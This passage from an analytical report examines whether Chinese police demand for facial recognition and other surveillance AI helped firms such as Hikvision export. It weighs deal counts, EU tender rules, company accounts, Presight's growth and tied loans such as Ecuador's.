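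The comparison also covers only products. Beraja's slides link state demand to Chinese firms' global competitiveness, but neither study tests whether data-rich contracts lead to more exports than data-scarce ones. The same group's trade paper, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, analyzes trade between countries. A firm-level test would probably be inconclusive, because there are perhaps a dozen exporters to divide between the two kinds of contract.

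### Procurement and exports in other industries

In other industries, Portuguese and Spanish exporters sold more abroad when demand at home fell, which seems at first to suggest the opposite.

The Chinese test, by contrast, records whether a firm begins to export, not how much it sells afterwards. A police contract could help a small firm make its first foreign sale but leave an established exporter with less time for foreign customers, and the test would detect only the first effect. The Portuguese firms most dependent on the government were also more likely to stop exporting, which fits this reading. Government work may help firms enter foreign markets or stay in them while limiting how much they sell there. None of the studies discussed here tested that combination for surveillance AI.

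Ugandan firms that started selling to the government sold less to other customers, while the Chinese firms released more commercial software after their first police contract. The Ugandan result measures sales, whereas the Chinese result counts new products in a software register. The industries also differ, since software costs almost nothing to copy. Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts in politically tense and calm prefectures and found no sign that politically motivated contracts held back commercial software.

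Comparing winners with losing bidders, as the Brazilian research on public contracts did, deals better with selection, because both groups wanted the work and thought they could do it. The Chinese database lists losing bids for some contracts, so a researcher could compare the winners and losers of the same police tender and see which later sold abroad. Close contests would be the most informative, because the losers would have been nearly as good as the winners. The number of exporters would still be small, and only a longer record of foreign sales would solve that.

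Arms are the closest comparison in subject matter. But the link between military budgets and arms exports is at the country level, so it cannot show whether the firms that supplied the army were the ones that sold abroad. The Chinese study follows individual suppliers, but it covers only one country and a few exporters.

### Data, money, reputation or approval

The software comparison gives the best clue to the role of money. Adjusting for contract value and firm size cut the advantage of police suppliers over other government suppliers from 9.8 products to 4.0. The researchers adjusted for both together, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to money. They made no such adjustment in the export test, so its result could simply reflect larger police contracts, which could have paid for a foreign sales office, for example.

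The effect of reputation is harder to find in the data. A foreign police force might trust a supplier to the Chinese police more than a supplier to a Chinese bank, which would produce the measured gap even if the product had not improved. But the study weights firms by subsidiaries, so small firms count least, and these are often the little-known ones that should gain most from reputation. The study also has no information on what foreign buyers knew. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition did help the authorities. Where police forces had bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that tends to bring out protesters had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A foreign interior ministry might pay for that, but only if it knew about it.

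The design cannot measure the effect of approval, because all the firms worked under the same national rules. Even if Beijing had changed the rules for everyone between 2013 and 2019, the adjustment for each contract's date would have removed the effect from the estimate.

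## Counts of international deals

The Chinese police contracts cover suppliers from only one country. A wider test needs a record of which countries sell surveillance AI and which buy it, but no government or international body keeps one.

### What customs data miss

Governments report their trade to the United Nations under a standard list of product codes, which sorts goods by what they physically are and has no code for AI. A camera that can match faces falls into the same class as one that can't, and a software licence that a police force downloads may never appear on a customs form. A safe city system is even harder to find, because it enters the country as cameras, servers, cables and engineers' time under many headings.

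Customs data can still show that a country is importing more Chinese electronics. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, combines this data with records from an Australian think tank and news data on protests, and argues that earlier work greatly overstates China's export of digital repression. But customs totals don't show whether a police force connected imported cameras to recognition software, so most researchers count deals that companies, governments or journalists have made public.

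### From a bibliography to 1,636 deals

The largest count grew out of an index of 176 countries that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. He listed the suppliers and looked for four kinds of AI surveillance: facial recognition, safe or smart cities, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. Chinese companies had sold to more than 60 countries, as The Japan Times (2019) reported, while the Japanese firm NEC had sold to 14 and the American firm IBM to 11.

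The index records whether a country has AI surveillance, but not how extensive it is, and does not separate lawful from unlawful uses. An updated version, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, covers 179 countries. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that governments in 97 of them had AI surveillance, and that 52 of the 97 were democracies.

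*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, turned the 2019 report into trade data. The economists used language software to identify the seller, the buyer, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city in the report's 1,300 bibliography entries. Research assistants checked the results and found that only 313 entries described an actual AI deal. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the report, another 15,351 sources, which brought the total to 1,377 deals.

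A report about surveillance states might have concentrated on notorious companies, so the researchers repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. They ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. To check the software, they read all 206 Google sources that it had rejected and found only two real deals. This suggests the software missed few deals in the sources they had, but the check can't detect deals that nobody announced.

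China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15% of the total. The United States had 215. The count includes sales to private companies, partly because local contractors often buy on a government's behalf. According to Kao, one of the four economists, the *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit the paper. The figures here come from the April 2025 version unless another is named.

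Comparing the two datasets gives a first, crude check on the launchpad claim. If 97 countries use AI surveillance and only 36 have a recorded export deal, at least 61 use it without a recorded export deal. Most of those 61 probably bought their systems abroad and had no home supplier to launch, so they don't count against the claim. But they show that a government's approval and enthusiasm are not enough to create an exporter.

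### Reading the main estimate

The economists compared China with other exporters and, at the same time, surveillance AI with other advanced products, instead of relying on the ranking. For the product comparison, they used 16 customs codes that they associated with frontier technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. They recorded whether there was any trade for each combination of exporter, importer and product, and they allowed for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

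Their main estimate, 0.474, is the difference between two gaps. In an invented example, two exporters of similar size each sell other frontier products to 40 countries out of 100, but one sells surveillance AI to 5 countries and the other to 52. The gap between them is zero for other products and 47 countries for surveillance AI, so the estimate would be 0.47. If the second exporter had also led by ten countries in other products, the estimate would be 0.37.

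China's lead over other exporters is 47 percentage points wider in surveillance AI than in the comparison products. This does not mean that China makes 47% of the sales, or that it sells 47% more than anyone else. The economists write that China's propensity to export surveillance AI is 47.4 points greater than its propensity to export other frontier products, which leaves out the comparison with other exporters.

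The size of the estimate depends heavily on which countries China is compared with. Most countries have no recorded exports of surveillance AI, which pulls the average for "other exporters" close to zero. Against the United States alone, the estimate is 0.172, so China still leads but by a much smaller margin.

The estimate also rests on only one country, China, so its small published standard error (0.03) is hard to take at face value. Anything peculiar to China, from its industrial policy to its diplomats, could affect the result. The economists partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with each of the other exporters in China's place. No other country's estimate came close to China's, and the American one was more than ten points lower. China's position is therefore unusual, but we can't tell from this exercise which of its peculiarities is responsible.

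The comparison also relies on two kinds of record. For robots or turbines, a single shipment in the customs data counts as trade, while a surveillance AI deal counts only if someone announced the contract. The customs codes are broad, and one of the 16 uses passenger cars in general to represent self-driving cars. If Chinese firms publicise their foreign contracts more than firms elsewhere do, that difference will look like an advantage in surveillance AI.

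### Sales to autocracies and weak democracies

The economists grouped importing countries by Polity score, a standard rating of how democratic a country is. Their averages for the 100 largest economies show that Chinese and American firms had different sales patterns.

| Average number of recorded deals per importing country | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
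| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much overall, as one would expect of richer countries. China is the exception. After adjusting for the importer's wealth and distance from China, the economists estimate that China's sales lean towards weak democracies and autocracies by 22.2 percentage points more in surveillance AI than in other frontier products. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. The American figure is −1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero.

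The September 2023 version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* puts 44% of China's deals in weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 24% of American deals. The averages in the table above, which appear in both versions, imply about 60% for China. China's raw share is therefore uncertain, but either figure is well above the American share.

IBM, Microsoft and Google all restricted such sales from 2018 onwards, which could have produced the difference, but they were three of 23 American firms in the data. When the economists kept only deals up to 2017, the American lean towards mature democracies was stronger than in the full period. China's lean was smaller in those years (16.6 points) and no longer clearly different from zero.

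The headline figures matter less for the launchpad claim than a test in the paper's appendix that compares China and the United States directly, by type of buyer. Among mature democracies, China had no advantage in surveillance AI. The estimate is −2.7 points, with a margin of error several times as large. China's whole lead came from weak democracies and autocracies, where it was about 32 points larger than among mature democracies.

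Chinese software's sales advantage does not extend to the mature democracies, so improvement through police contracts at home does not seem enough to explain it. Those countries may distrust Chinese suppliers, or the software may be good at things that their police don't want to do or can't lawfully do. It is also possible that improvement at home had little effect on exports and that Chinese firms sold where American firms were less interested.

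The third finding is that, in weak democracies and autocracies, a one standard deviation rise in unrest went with a 7.3 percentage point rise in the probability of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year, or 9 to 10 points after adjusting for each country's trend, trade and income. Deals did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. Imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not, which makes it less likely that the deals were a by-product of general Chinese attention.

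The economists say they found no such link for American AI. Their American estimates, at 11 to 24 points, are larger than the Chinese ones but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data are too thin to show that unrest leads governments to turn to China in particular. The speed is also odd, because a government that needs a national camera network usually has to find the money, agree on a design and sign a contract, and doing all of that within the year of the protests would be quick.

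The evidence on what happened afterwards in the buying countries is suggestive at best. Among the weak democracies and autocracies that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI in times of unrest, 1 in 21 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 in 23 among those that bought less. The economists treat both the purchases and the decline of elections as results of a government's move towards tighter control, and don't claim that the cameras caused the decline. Imports of American AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is noisier.

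### Home demand as an explanation

None of these regressions includes a measure of demand in the exporter's home market, yet the economists have become more confident about its role. *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022), an outline for a Brookings event, hypothesized that the Chinese government's demand for facial recognition could make Chinese firms more competitive abroad. The 2023 version says at one point that China's advantage "could stem in part" from that demand, and at another that the data show demand translating into exports. In 2025 they write that it "appears" to do so. As evidence, they cite their own earlier finding that police suppliers became more likely to export, which rests on very few firms.

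They also list other possible explanations, including subsidies, tax breaks and programmes to recruit AI talent. A comparison between countries can't rank these, because China is only one data point. Tocoian's study of arms exports could compare each country's military budget with its sales. The equivalent here would be to compare each exporter's spending on surveillance with its deals, but nobody has compiled the spending figures for the 36 exporters.

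The deal data allow one rough check on whether heavy police demand at home is the main driver of exports. China had 158 smart city deals, the category closest to police surveillance, and Germany had 124. According to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, China announced in 2017 that it had completed a network of 176 million surveillance cameras, about two for every resident of Germany. German police forces have nothing comparable. If police demand at home were the main driver, Germany should rank much lower.

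Germany may have come close to China's total through its strength in engineering and the reach of companies such as Bosch. In that case, a country can do so without China's home market, and China's rank is poor evidence that its home market is the reason for it. Alternatively, the smart city label may be too loose. One German deal in the dataset is Bosch's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, a sale into China. If many German deals are of that sort, they are poor evidence about policing, and some of the 158 Chinese deals may be too.

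Germany's total undermines the inference from the ranking, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that Chinese firms would have sold less abroad without their police customers. A product can succeed for several reasons, and the mix can differ between exporters.

Contract values are also inconclusive. The median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from other countries $21.5 million, so the Chinese total isn't made up of unusually small sales. But the economists know the value of only about 5% of deals, perhaps 80 in all, and they don't know what the buyers received for the money. If a large home market had made Chinese systems cheaper, a Chinese contract for $22 million might include twice as many cameras as a German contract for the same amount, and the data wouldn't show the difference.

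### What goes unannounced

The dataset includes only deals that someone has made public. Publicizing a sale to a foreign police force can help a firm in some markets and embarrass it in others, and American firms may keep quiet about sales to autocracies. The economists point out that companies do issue press releases about such customers, including an American company with a customer in Kuwait and a Chinese one with a customer in Saudi Arabia. When they reran the comparison without the United States, China's estimate rose slightly, to 0.494. This check addresses underreporting by American firms, but not underreporting by European firms or exaggeration by Chinese firms.

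Huawei may have exaggerated its international reach. Its 2018 annual report claimed safe city customers in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) compares that claim with reports by Western research groups from 2018 and 2019, which found Chinese surveillance technology in 18, 43 and 52 countries. Huawei declined to give Greitens a list of its countries, and she suspects the true number lies between the two sets of figures. Her team searched company, government and media sources in four languages and found the technology in at least 80 countries.

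| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Countries with Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein | Any of four kinds of AI surveillance | Up to 2019 | More than 60 |
| Greitens | Integrated platforms for police and public security | 2008–2019 | At least 80 |
| *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* | Announced AI deals with the 100 largest economies | 2008–2021 | 83 |
| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects recorded by AidData | 2000–2017 | 64 |
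| Huawei | Its own safe city systems | Up to 2018 | More than 100, including regions |

The counts have similar totals but use different definitions. Greitens counts only systems that bring data together in a command centre, so she excludes cities that merely bought cameras from Hikvision. Carter and Carter's 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, include ordinary telecoms networks. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review of this research, notes that some researchers treat any digital infrastructure as surveillance technology, while others include only smart city projects. It also found little direct evidence that Chinese products are better suited to authoritarian use than other countries' products.

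Counting deals also gives the same weight to purchases of very different sizes. Nigeria has put more than $470 million into Chinese surveillance systems, according to a study of 11 African countries reported by ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. That is roughly 20 times the median contract, but a dataset of announcements might record it as one deal or several, depending on the number of press releases.

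### Reasons on the buyer's side

Greitens found that countries were more likely to adopt China's platforms if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said they bought the systems to control crime and attract investment. Mayors, governors or local police chiefs often choose the system, and they may want results before the next election. A closed system that works soon after delivery suits them better than a flexible one that takes longer to set up.

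Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese platforms. Her finding and the 22-point lean seem to conflict because they measure different things. Greitens looked at whether a country had a platform at all, and Chinese platforms had reached France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. The economists compared China's sales of surveillance AI with its sales of other products. Even in their data, the raw difference is only 2.2 deals per country against 1.6.

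Carter and Carter agree with Greitens on this point. Huawei's projects went to countries with large markets, demand for cheap telecoms and a history of Chinese aid, and the type of government didn't predict which countries received them. Carter and Carter also compared each recipient with a statistical composite of countries without Huawei projects, and found that the projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and online censorship in autocracies but not in democracies.

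On aid, though, they disagree with the economists, who found that recipients of Chinese aid were no more likely to buy China's surveillance AI. The source of the data may explain the difference. AidData looks for Chinese state finance, so its records, unlike press releases, are more likely to include a Huawei project if it came with official money. Such projects will cluster in countries that China already supports.

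In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2025) reports a finding from a working paper with Edward Goldring that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology is whether a country has a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. She describes some customers as authoritarian leaders who want to stay in power and others as governments with a genuine crime problem, for whom China is the partner whose help is "available, quick, cost-effective, and relevant".

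Crime rates and partnerships explain which countries buy from China, but they are not evidence against the launchpad claim. All of those countries face the same Chinese home market, so comparing them can't show its effect. The launchpad claim is also compatible with buyers' demand. A mayor in a violent city wants a system that is ready now, and it may be ready partly because hundreds of Chinese cities have already paid for it.

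It is harder to know what the mayor would have done otherwise. Greitens mentions that IBM had smart city projects in three Philippine cities while Huawei was building its own in Manila. Where another company could supply a system, the advantage Chinese firms get from their home market may change the supplier but leave the number of systems about the same. Neither her dataset nor the economists' dataset includes losing bids.

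### Police training and cooperation

Newer datasets record contact between Chinese and foreign police, which is relevant to whether foreign buyers know what Chinese police use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted nearly 900 Chinese training courses for police and security forces from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The Strauss Center at the University of Texas published *China's Authoritarian Exports* in 2025. A related paper by Greitens, which the center reported on in June 2026, found that China had signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006.

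Training is the closest thing in the international data to a reference deployment, because a visiting officer may see a command centre at work and go home wanting one. But the 138 countries that received training far outnumber those with Chinese surveillance platforms, so a course clearly doesn't guarantee a sale. Some courses may also come with a system the country has already bought, in which case the sale came first. Comparing the dates of courses and deals would show the order. Even then, countries that send officers to China tend to be on good terms with it already, so the comparison would need to separate the effect of what the officers saw from the effect of that existing relationship.

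## Tender files, loans and company accounts

Police officers who train in China may go home impressed, but their governments still have to go through a formal purchasing process. Procurement rules set out what a buyer can require of a supplier, and buyers usually require past contracts. Company accounts show how much suppliers earn at home and abroad, and whether domestic or foreign revenue grew first.

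### Past contracts as an entry requirement

Public buyers in the EU follow a 2014 directive that separates the choice of who may compete from the choice of the best offer. Article 58, which covers who may compete, lets a buyer require a minimum level of experience and ask for references from past contracts. This requirement is optional and must be proportionate to the contract.

Annex XII of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists the proof that a buyer can accept. For goods and services, this proof is a list of the firm's main deliveries over at most the past three years, with sums, dates and recipients. The recipients can be public or private, and the annex does not distinguish between home and foreign ones. A facial recognition firm can therefore list a hospital, an airport or a police force on another continent. Herta could cite its deliveries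 to Indian railway stations in a European bid, if they were recent enough.

If a government banned police facial recognition, a firm's home references would no longer count after the three-year limit unless the buyer accepted older ones, which the annex allows where competition would otherwise suffer. The firm would still qualify if it had found foreign customers in the meantime, but otherwise it might not, so a ban could take several years to affect exports.

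Home authorisation appears only once in these rules. Article 58 lets a foreign buyer ask for proof that a firm has any authorisation it needs to provide a service in its own country. This could apply to a company that needs a licence to run a security control room, but would not normally apply to a software supplier, because laws such as Sweden's regulate what the police do with the software. The annex also does not require the firm to show that a past customer was entitled to use what it bought, so even an unauthorised system like the one in Nice could go on the list.

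A firm without references can instead offer samples or certificates from recognised testing bodies. For complex products, the buyer can have an official body in the supplier's country check the firm's technical capacity, if that body agrees. The directive also lets a bidder rely on the experience of a partner that will do the relevant part of the work. A young software firm with no police customers of its own can therefore bid alongside an established installer.

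The World Bank's standard tender documents for large installations work in a similar way. The borrowing government specifies how many similar contracts a bidder must have completed, and how large and recent they must be. It mostly doesn't matter where the work took place, so a contract in Nairobi counts as much as one in the firm's own capital. But a firm's first few contracts are usually at home, and a firm that can't get those has no contracts to list in its bid.

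### What home revenue does for a bidder

Home sales also help a firm show that it is big enough for a contract. Under Article 58, a buyer can require a minimum yearly turnover, normally no more than twice the value of the contract. This could matter for a firm such as Presight, a listed company in Abu Dhabi that sells AI systems mainly to governments. Presight (2026) told investors that in late 2025 it signed a $114 million contract with Albania's interior ministry for a smart city platform and command system covering 20 cities and 28 border points.

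Albania is outside the EU, so the directive did not govern the purchase. If it had, the ministry could have required a yearly turnover of up to $228 million, or about AED 837 million. CXO Insight Middle East reported that Presight earned AED 508.2 million abroad in 2024, which was 23% of its revenue. Its foreign sales alone would have fallen short of that maximum, but its total turnover of about AED 2.2 billion was more than two and a half times as large. In 2025 its foreign revenue passed AED 1.1 billion, which would have been enough by itself.

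If this is typical, home revenue matters most for a firm's first large contract abroad. Home revenue also matters less if the buyer asks for turnover in the same field, as Article 58 allows. For example, Presight's majority-owned subsidiary AIQ sells AI to the oil industry, so its revenue would do little to satisfy a ministry that wanted experience with city surveillance.

When Presight's chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, described the Albanian contract to investors, he discussed the platform and the sites but not competing bids. We therefore can't tell whether the ministry gave Presight credit for its work in the UAE, or whether a rival without such a record offered a lower price.

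### When references earn points

Some buyers use references both to decide which firms can compete and to award points, which can change the winner. EU rules discourage counting the same experience twice. For example, Annex XII accepts staff qualifications as proof of ability only if the buyer does not also score them when comparing offers. Buyers outside the EU have more freedom.

Suppose a ministry outside the EU wants a system about the size of the one Albania bought. It scores bids on technical quality (up to 60 points), price (up to 30) and past installations (two points each, up to 10). The lowest bidder gets all 30 points for price, and any other bidder gets 30 times the lowest price divided by its own price. The bidders and weights are invented, but the higher price comes from Albania's purchase.

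| | Firm with five police installations at home | Rival with one installation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $114 million | $100 million |
| Points for price | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Points for technical quality | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Points for past installations | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 86.3 | 82.0 |

The firm with the home contracts wins because of them, although it charges 14% more for the same quality. It could charge up to about $136 million and still win. If the ministry instead required one past installation for entry and gave no points for more, the rival would win by 80 points to 76.3.

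Five foreign installations would have earned the same ten points. A home contract gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is easier to win than a foreign one, which is likely when the home police favour local suppliers. The ministry buys one system in both versions, so the points affect only which firm supplies it.

### What Chinese procurement records show

Buyers can also set performance requirements instead of asking for references. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a procurement notice from Liaoning province in north-eastern China for equipment that could recognise more than a hundred makes of car with 97% certainty by day and 93% at night. A supplier can meet a requirement like that in a trial without having had a police customer. But a firm that has trained its software on Chinese roads will find the trial easier, so experience could count even where no rule mentions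 it.

The most recent study of such records is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks. It uses government and corporate records to trace surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and they were buying AI systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. Hikvision and Uniview were among the main makers of the equipment. The projects relied largely on domestic distributors, especially China's three largest telecoms companies.

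Distributors complicate the evidence from Chinese contracts. If a telecoms company signs with the police and fits Hikvision cameras, a study that records only the signatory will miss the camera maker. Beraja and colleagues compared firms by their first government contract. Some firms that they classed as suppliers to hospitals or banks may already have supplied the police through a distributor. That would reduce the difference between these firms and the police suppliers, so the study could understate the effect of police contracts.

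The contract structure also affects which firm can cite the work. In an EU tender, the telecoms company could list the police bureau as its customer, while the camera maker could list only its delivery to the telecoms company. A visiting official who saw the command centre would probably notice the logo on the screens and know nothing about the contract, so formal and informal references can benefit different firms.

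Kondi's records cover purchases in four regions and contain nothing about exports, so they can't show whether the equipment makers sold more abroad because of these purchases. The regions were also chosen because surveillance there is especially severe, so police elsewhere in China, such as in an east coast city, may buy differently.

### Hikvision's home and overseas revenue

Hikvision publishes its home and overseas revenue every year. The figures below, in billions of renminbi, are from its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

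| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security business at home: public-service customers | 16.1 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Security business at home: all customers | 46.1 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 39.8 |
| Security business overseas | 22.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| All overseas revenue, including newer businesses | – | 29.0 | 31.9 | 34.3 |

Hikvision's sales to Chinese public-service customers, who include the police, were 20% lower in 2025 than in 2022, while its overseas security business grew by 24%. Hikvision lists cuts in public spending and the weak property market among its risks, which suggests that the decline in sales had more to do with its customers' budgets than with its products.

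The pattern looks like the Portuguese and Spanish one, in which firms sold more abroad when demand at home fell, but the yearly figures fit that explanation less well. Hikvision's domestic security sales grew by 1.6% in 2023, then fell by 6% in 2024 and 9.5% in 2025, while its overseas security sales grew by 8.8%, 8.4% and 4.7%. If weak demand at home were pushing the company abroad, its overseas growth should have been fastest in 2025, but it was slowest that year. Three years are too few to settle this, and US trade restrictions worked against the company throughout.

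Home and foreign sales grew side by side for most of Hikvision's history. The directors' letter at the start of the 2024 report describes 20 years of developing overseas markets. Hikvision was founded in 2001, so it must have started looking abroad within a few years. The accounts don't show foreign sales beginning only after the home market had matured, and figures for the years after 2022 can't show which helped the other at the start.

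The accounts give some information about price. A firm that used profits from Chinese police contracts to undercut its rivals abroad should earn thinner margins there. Hikvision's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 46.5% overseas and 45.5% at home in 2025. In 2024 it was 46.1% overseas and 42.6% at home. This is evidence against selling below cost, but large home orders may have lowered production costs enough for Hikvision to undercut its rivals and still earn a good margin. Home customers also help pay for research, on which Hikvision spent RMB 11.75 billion in 2025, probably more than its profit from public-service sales that year.

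Much of this foreign revenue has little to do with governments. Direct sales made up just over 30% of Hikvision's international business in 2025. The rest went through distributors, who sell to shops, offices and installers. A shopkeeper buying a few cameras does not ask for references from a Chinese police bureau. Hikvision's largest single customer worldwide brought in less than half a per cent of its revenue. If home police contracts help the company abroad by serving as references, the effect should appear mainly in direct sales, which include large projects. The company wants direct sales to make up a larger share of its international business.

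Hikvision's newer businesses, which include robots, home cameras, car electronics and thermal imaging, also need to be separated out. They supplied almost half of the growth in overseas revenue in 2025. Hikvision's figures for the overseas share of revenue differ because some leave these businesses out. Hikvision (2026), a press release, gives 29.42% for 2025, which counts only overseas sales of the main security business. The share is 37% when the newer businesses are included.

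Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival, depends even more on foreign customers. Its revenue of RMB 15.18 billion in the first half of 2025 came almost equally from home and abroad, according to Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Revenue rose only 2.12% from a year earlier. Both companies had a large, stagnant home market and a foreign business of comparable size. Because they also faced the same Chinese budgets and similar foreign restrictions, Dahua adds little independent evidence about the cause.

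### Presight, a seller from a small home market

Presight comes from a country of about eleven million people, yet it earned about the same share of its 2025 revenue abroad as Hikvision did. Presight reported international revenue of AED 1.17 billion, 38.5% of its total, while Hikvision's overseas revenue was about fifteen times larger in dollars. The home-market effect concerns the size of a country's industry, so the dollar comparison is the relevant one, and the firm from the large market is well ahead. But a small home market was evidently enough to get a firm started.

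Presight's chief executive, Pramotedham, told investors that the company's record with the UAE government was "a unique foundation" for expansion abroad, and he named Abu Dhabi Police among its clients. He also described Kazakhstan as a market where Presight used capabilities built in the UAE. He has good reason to present the home and foreign businesses to shareholders as a single success, so his statements are better evidence of Presight's sales pitch than of what persuaded the buyers.

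The timing seems at first to support him. Presight already had a substantial government business at home when its international revenue was about AED 145 million in 2023. International revenue reached AED 508 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Total home revenue also kept rising, from roughly AED 1.7 billion in 2024 to AED 1.86 billion in 2025.

That last increase is misleading because the accounts include AIQ for only seven months of 2024 but all of 2025. Excluding AIQ, Presight's revenue grew by 25%, or about AED 440 million, while its international revenue grew by about AED 660 million. AIQ did almost all its business at home and won its first long-term international contract only in 2026, according to Presight's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Home revenue from the rest of the company therefore fell in 2025 by roughly AED 220 million, or 17%.

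Presight's sales abroad began growing quickly after years of home contracts, and rose fastest in a year when its original home business shrank. This record partly supports both the view that home contracts help a firm sell abroad and the view that they compete with foreign projects for engineers' time. Accounting rules may also explain some of the pattern, since firms book revenue on large projects as they complete stages, and about half of Presight's international revenue for 2025 fell in the last quarter.

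Presight reported total revenue of AED 1.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and AED 2.5 billion of renewals and new agreements at home in the second quarter. International markets made up 26.7% of the revenue, up from 24.6% a year earlier, as TradeArabia reported. Those shares imply that home revenue grew by about 25% and foreign revenue by about 40%. The international share was higher for the whole of 2025, at 38.5%, but the difference is mostly seasonal, so half-years are best compared with half-years.

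Presight's closeness to the UAE state is another possible cause. The country's minister of industry chairs the company's board. In Kazakhstan, Presight has supplied a smart city system for the capital, invested in a research laboratory with the government and launched a supercomputer cluster. A Kazakh official choosing a supplier would have weighed investment and relations with Abu Dhabi as well as any police reference. Much of Presight's revenue is also unrelated to surveillance. Its home contracts in late 2025 included software for charging electric taxis and for maintaining a nuclear plant.

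### Loans that come with a supplier

A tied loan is one the borrower must spend on suppliers from the lender's country. China's policy banks often lend on these terms, which can make the rest of a tender almost irrelevant because firms from other countries can't compete for the money.

Ecuador's eight-year, $240 million loan for ECU 911 shows how credit can matter more than price. If Ecuador repaid the principal in six equal instalments after the two-year grace period, it would have paid about $17 million a year in interest for the first two years and $94 million in interest altogether. If the loan covered the whole price and a rival had offered the same system for $190 million in cash, the rival's offer would have cost Ecuador $144 million less overall, but the $190 million would have been due at the start, when the government was short of money. A president facing an election within a few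 years could rationally prefer the loan, whatever either supplier had done for its own police.

References could still matter under tied credit, because the borrower might be able to choose among Chinese firms and could prefer one with a long list of police customers. If Huawei won, its home contracts would explain only why it beat other Chinese companies, since the loan would already have limited the choice to them.

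Credit can also depend on home sales. A state bank is more likely to back a company that has already built similar systems, and in China such a company usually has government customers. Home contracts can therefore lead to exports partly through loans, and a researcher who excluded every loan-financed deal would understate the launchpad effect. Separating the effect of credit from that of home sales would require cases where the same bank offered similar terms for suppliers with and without a record at home.

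Tied loans are a plausible explanation for national systems bought under a single large contract, like Ecuador's, but they can hardly account for most of Hikvision's overseas revenue, which comes from small orders through distributors. Direct subsidies don't look large enough to explain it either. Hikvision, which a state-owned group controls, recorded RMB 638 million of government subsidies as one-off income in 2025, equal to 4.5% of its net profit. Total support was higher, because that figure excludes subsidies the company regards as part of its normal business.

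### Government custom as advertising

Some governments have tried to make home contracts more useful to exporters. Britain set up a scheme that lets security firms advertise that they supply the government, for example in brochures and at trade fairs. Public bodies often discourage such advertising for fear of seeming to endorse a product, but officials evidently believed it would matter to foreign buyers.

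The scheme could serve as an experiment on whether reputation at home helps firms export. Joining changes only the visibility of a firm's home sales. Its product stays the same, and it gets no new data or extra government money. If its exports then rose by more than those of similar government suppliers outside the scheme, reputation would be the likely reason. However, firms choose when to join, and many would do so just as they were preparing to sell abroad, so a researcher would have to compare them with firms that had the same plans. The number of firms that joined measures interest in exporting but does not by itself show whether they succeeded.

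In its 2012 policy for the security industry, the European Commission argued that American firms benefited from a large, unified home market and a recognised national brand, while European firms needed separate approval in each member state and had no equivalent brand. It proposed common EU certification, starting with airport screening equipment and alarm systems, and wanted public bodies to help pay for new technology before it reached the market.

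Common certification would work differently from the British scheme, because a firm can earn a certificate for its product without having sold anything to its own government. It could therefore weaken the link between home purchases and exports. A firm from a small country, or from one whose police buy elsewhere, could offer a certificate instead of a reference. Annex XII already lets buyers accept such certificates. For facial recognition, though, a certificate of accuracy would cover only part of what a police force wants to know. The force also needs to know whether officers can run the system every day, and buyers tend to ask other police about that.

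## Case histories of what buyers saw before they bought

Police forces that buy from abroad can ask earlier customers how a system performs, and some go to see it themselves. Of the seven cases below, five ended in a sale, one in an export licence and one in a lost bid. In each, it matters whether a public body in the seller's country used the technology first, whether the buyer saw or cited that use, who paid, and what the seller's government did to permit or promote the sale.

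### Ecuador's visits to Beijing

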